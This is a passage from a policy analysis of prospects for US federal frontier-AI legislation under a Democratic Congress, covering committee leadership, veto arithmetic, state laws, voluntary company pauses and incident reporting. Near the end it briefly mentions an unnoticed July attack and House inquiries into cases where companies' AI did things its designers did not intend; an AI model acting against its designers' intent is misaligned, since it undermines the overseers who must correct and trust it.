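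- **Armed Services:** Jack Reed, one of Romney's partners on S. 5616, would replace Roger Wicker and help negotiate the next defense bill.

An oversight bill therefore has a much better chance of a committee vote than one had in 2026. The same changes should also help chip-export bills, so the gap between the two kinds of bill may not narrow.

Democrats still have to agree on a bill. Representative Lori Trahan plans to push for independent experts to test leading models against safety standards and for clearer liability, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to curb superintelligence and stop new data centres. Scott Peters, a moderate from California, has complained that the discussion is "pretty populist, pretty devoid of fact". Chuck Schumer, the likely majority leader, has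 named data centres' effect on electricity bills as a priority, which Congress could address without regulating frontier models.

Democrats may also hesitate to give new powers to the Commerce Department. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, has promised to investigate Nvidia and "corrupt abuse of power" by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). The FRONTIER Act would let Lutnick suspend AI models and choose the official who licenses verifiers. Democrats could require Senate confirmation for that official or give the job to another agency.

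The Senate and the president remain the biggest obstacles. A party with 52 senators would need eight from the other side to end debate on a bill and 15 to override a veto. In the House, an override takes 290 votes if every member votes. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that the threat of a veto favours light-touch rules. That is probably true of an ordinary bill, but Cantwell opposes a light-touch approach, so the range of bills that both she and Trump could accept may be very small.

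An AI provision would be harder to veto as part of the defense bill, because Trump would have to reject the whole military policy law to stop it. Ed Mills, an analyst at the financial firm Raymond James, mentioned must-pass bills as an option and told Reuters that the chance of legislation is "much higher than people anticipate". If Democrats lead the committees, incident reporting or government testing could plausibly get into the defense bill that Congress writes in late 2027. Republican negotiators could still object, and the bill would need some Republican votes to pass the Senate.

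Two Democrats and a Republican are also starting a House caucus on AI safety and innovation. Unlike a committee, it can't approve bills, but it could help members agree on a text before the next incident.

### Whether Congress is right to wait

Some people think Congress need not hurry. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In September California added systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. Even some supporters of regulation prefer state action. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said in June that states "should continue to lead on AI protections", although he has since backed federal bills on shutdowns and incident reporting.

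Companies have also shown some restraint without a federal law. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and said three days later that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. Waiting can prevent mistakes too. If Congress had passed S. 5616 in 2024, the law's compute threshold would now exclude some of the most capable models, and only another act of Congress could lower it.

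Supporters of a federal law can answer that a company may drop a voluntary promise whenever it becomes expensive. On the day of the White House accord, a New York Times story described OpenAI staff warning that the company supervised its model tests too loosely. Executives dismissed the warnings to avoid delaying releases, according to Lau and colleagues' summary of the story. State laws can be enforced, but they mostly require disclosure.

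Voluntary restraint also carries legal risk. Four paying subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action in September, claiming that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI had broken antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. The suit may fail, but a company has a much better defence if a statute requires it to slow down than if it seems to have agreed to do so with its competitors.

There is a fairly good case for waiting to set detailed safety standards, which could soon be out of date. The case for delaying incident reporting is much weaker, because Congress needs to know what is going wrong before it can write good standards. Lange reports that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face noticed the July attack at first. In October, Lofgren and other senior House Democrats had to write to five companies to ask about cases in which their AI had done things its designers didn't intend. From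 January they can subpoena the answers, but they will still need to know which companies to ask.
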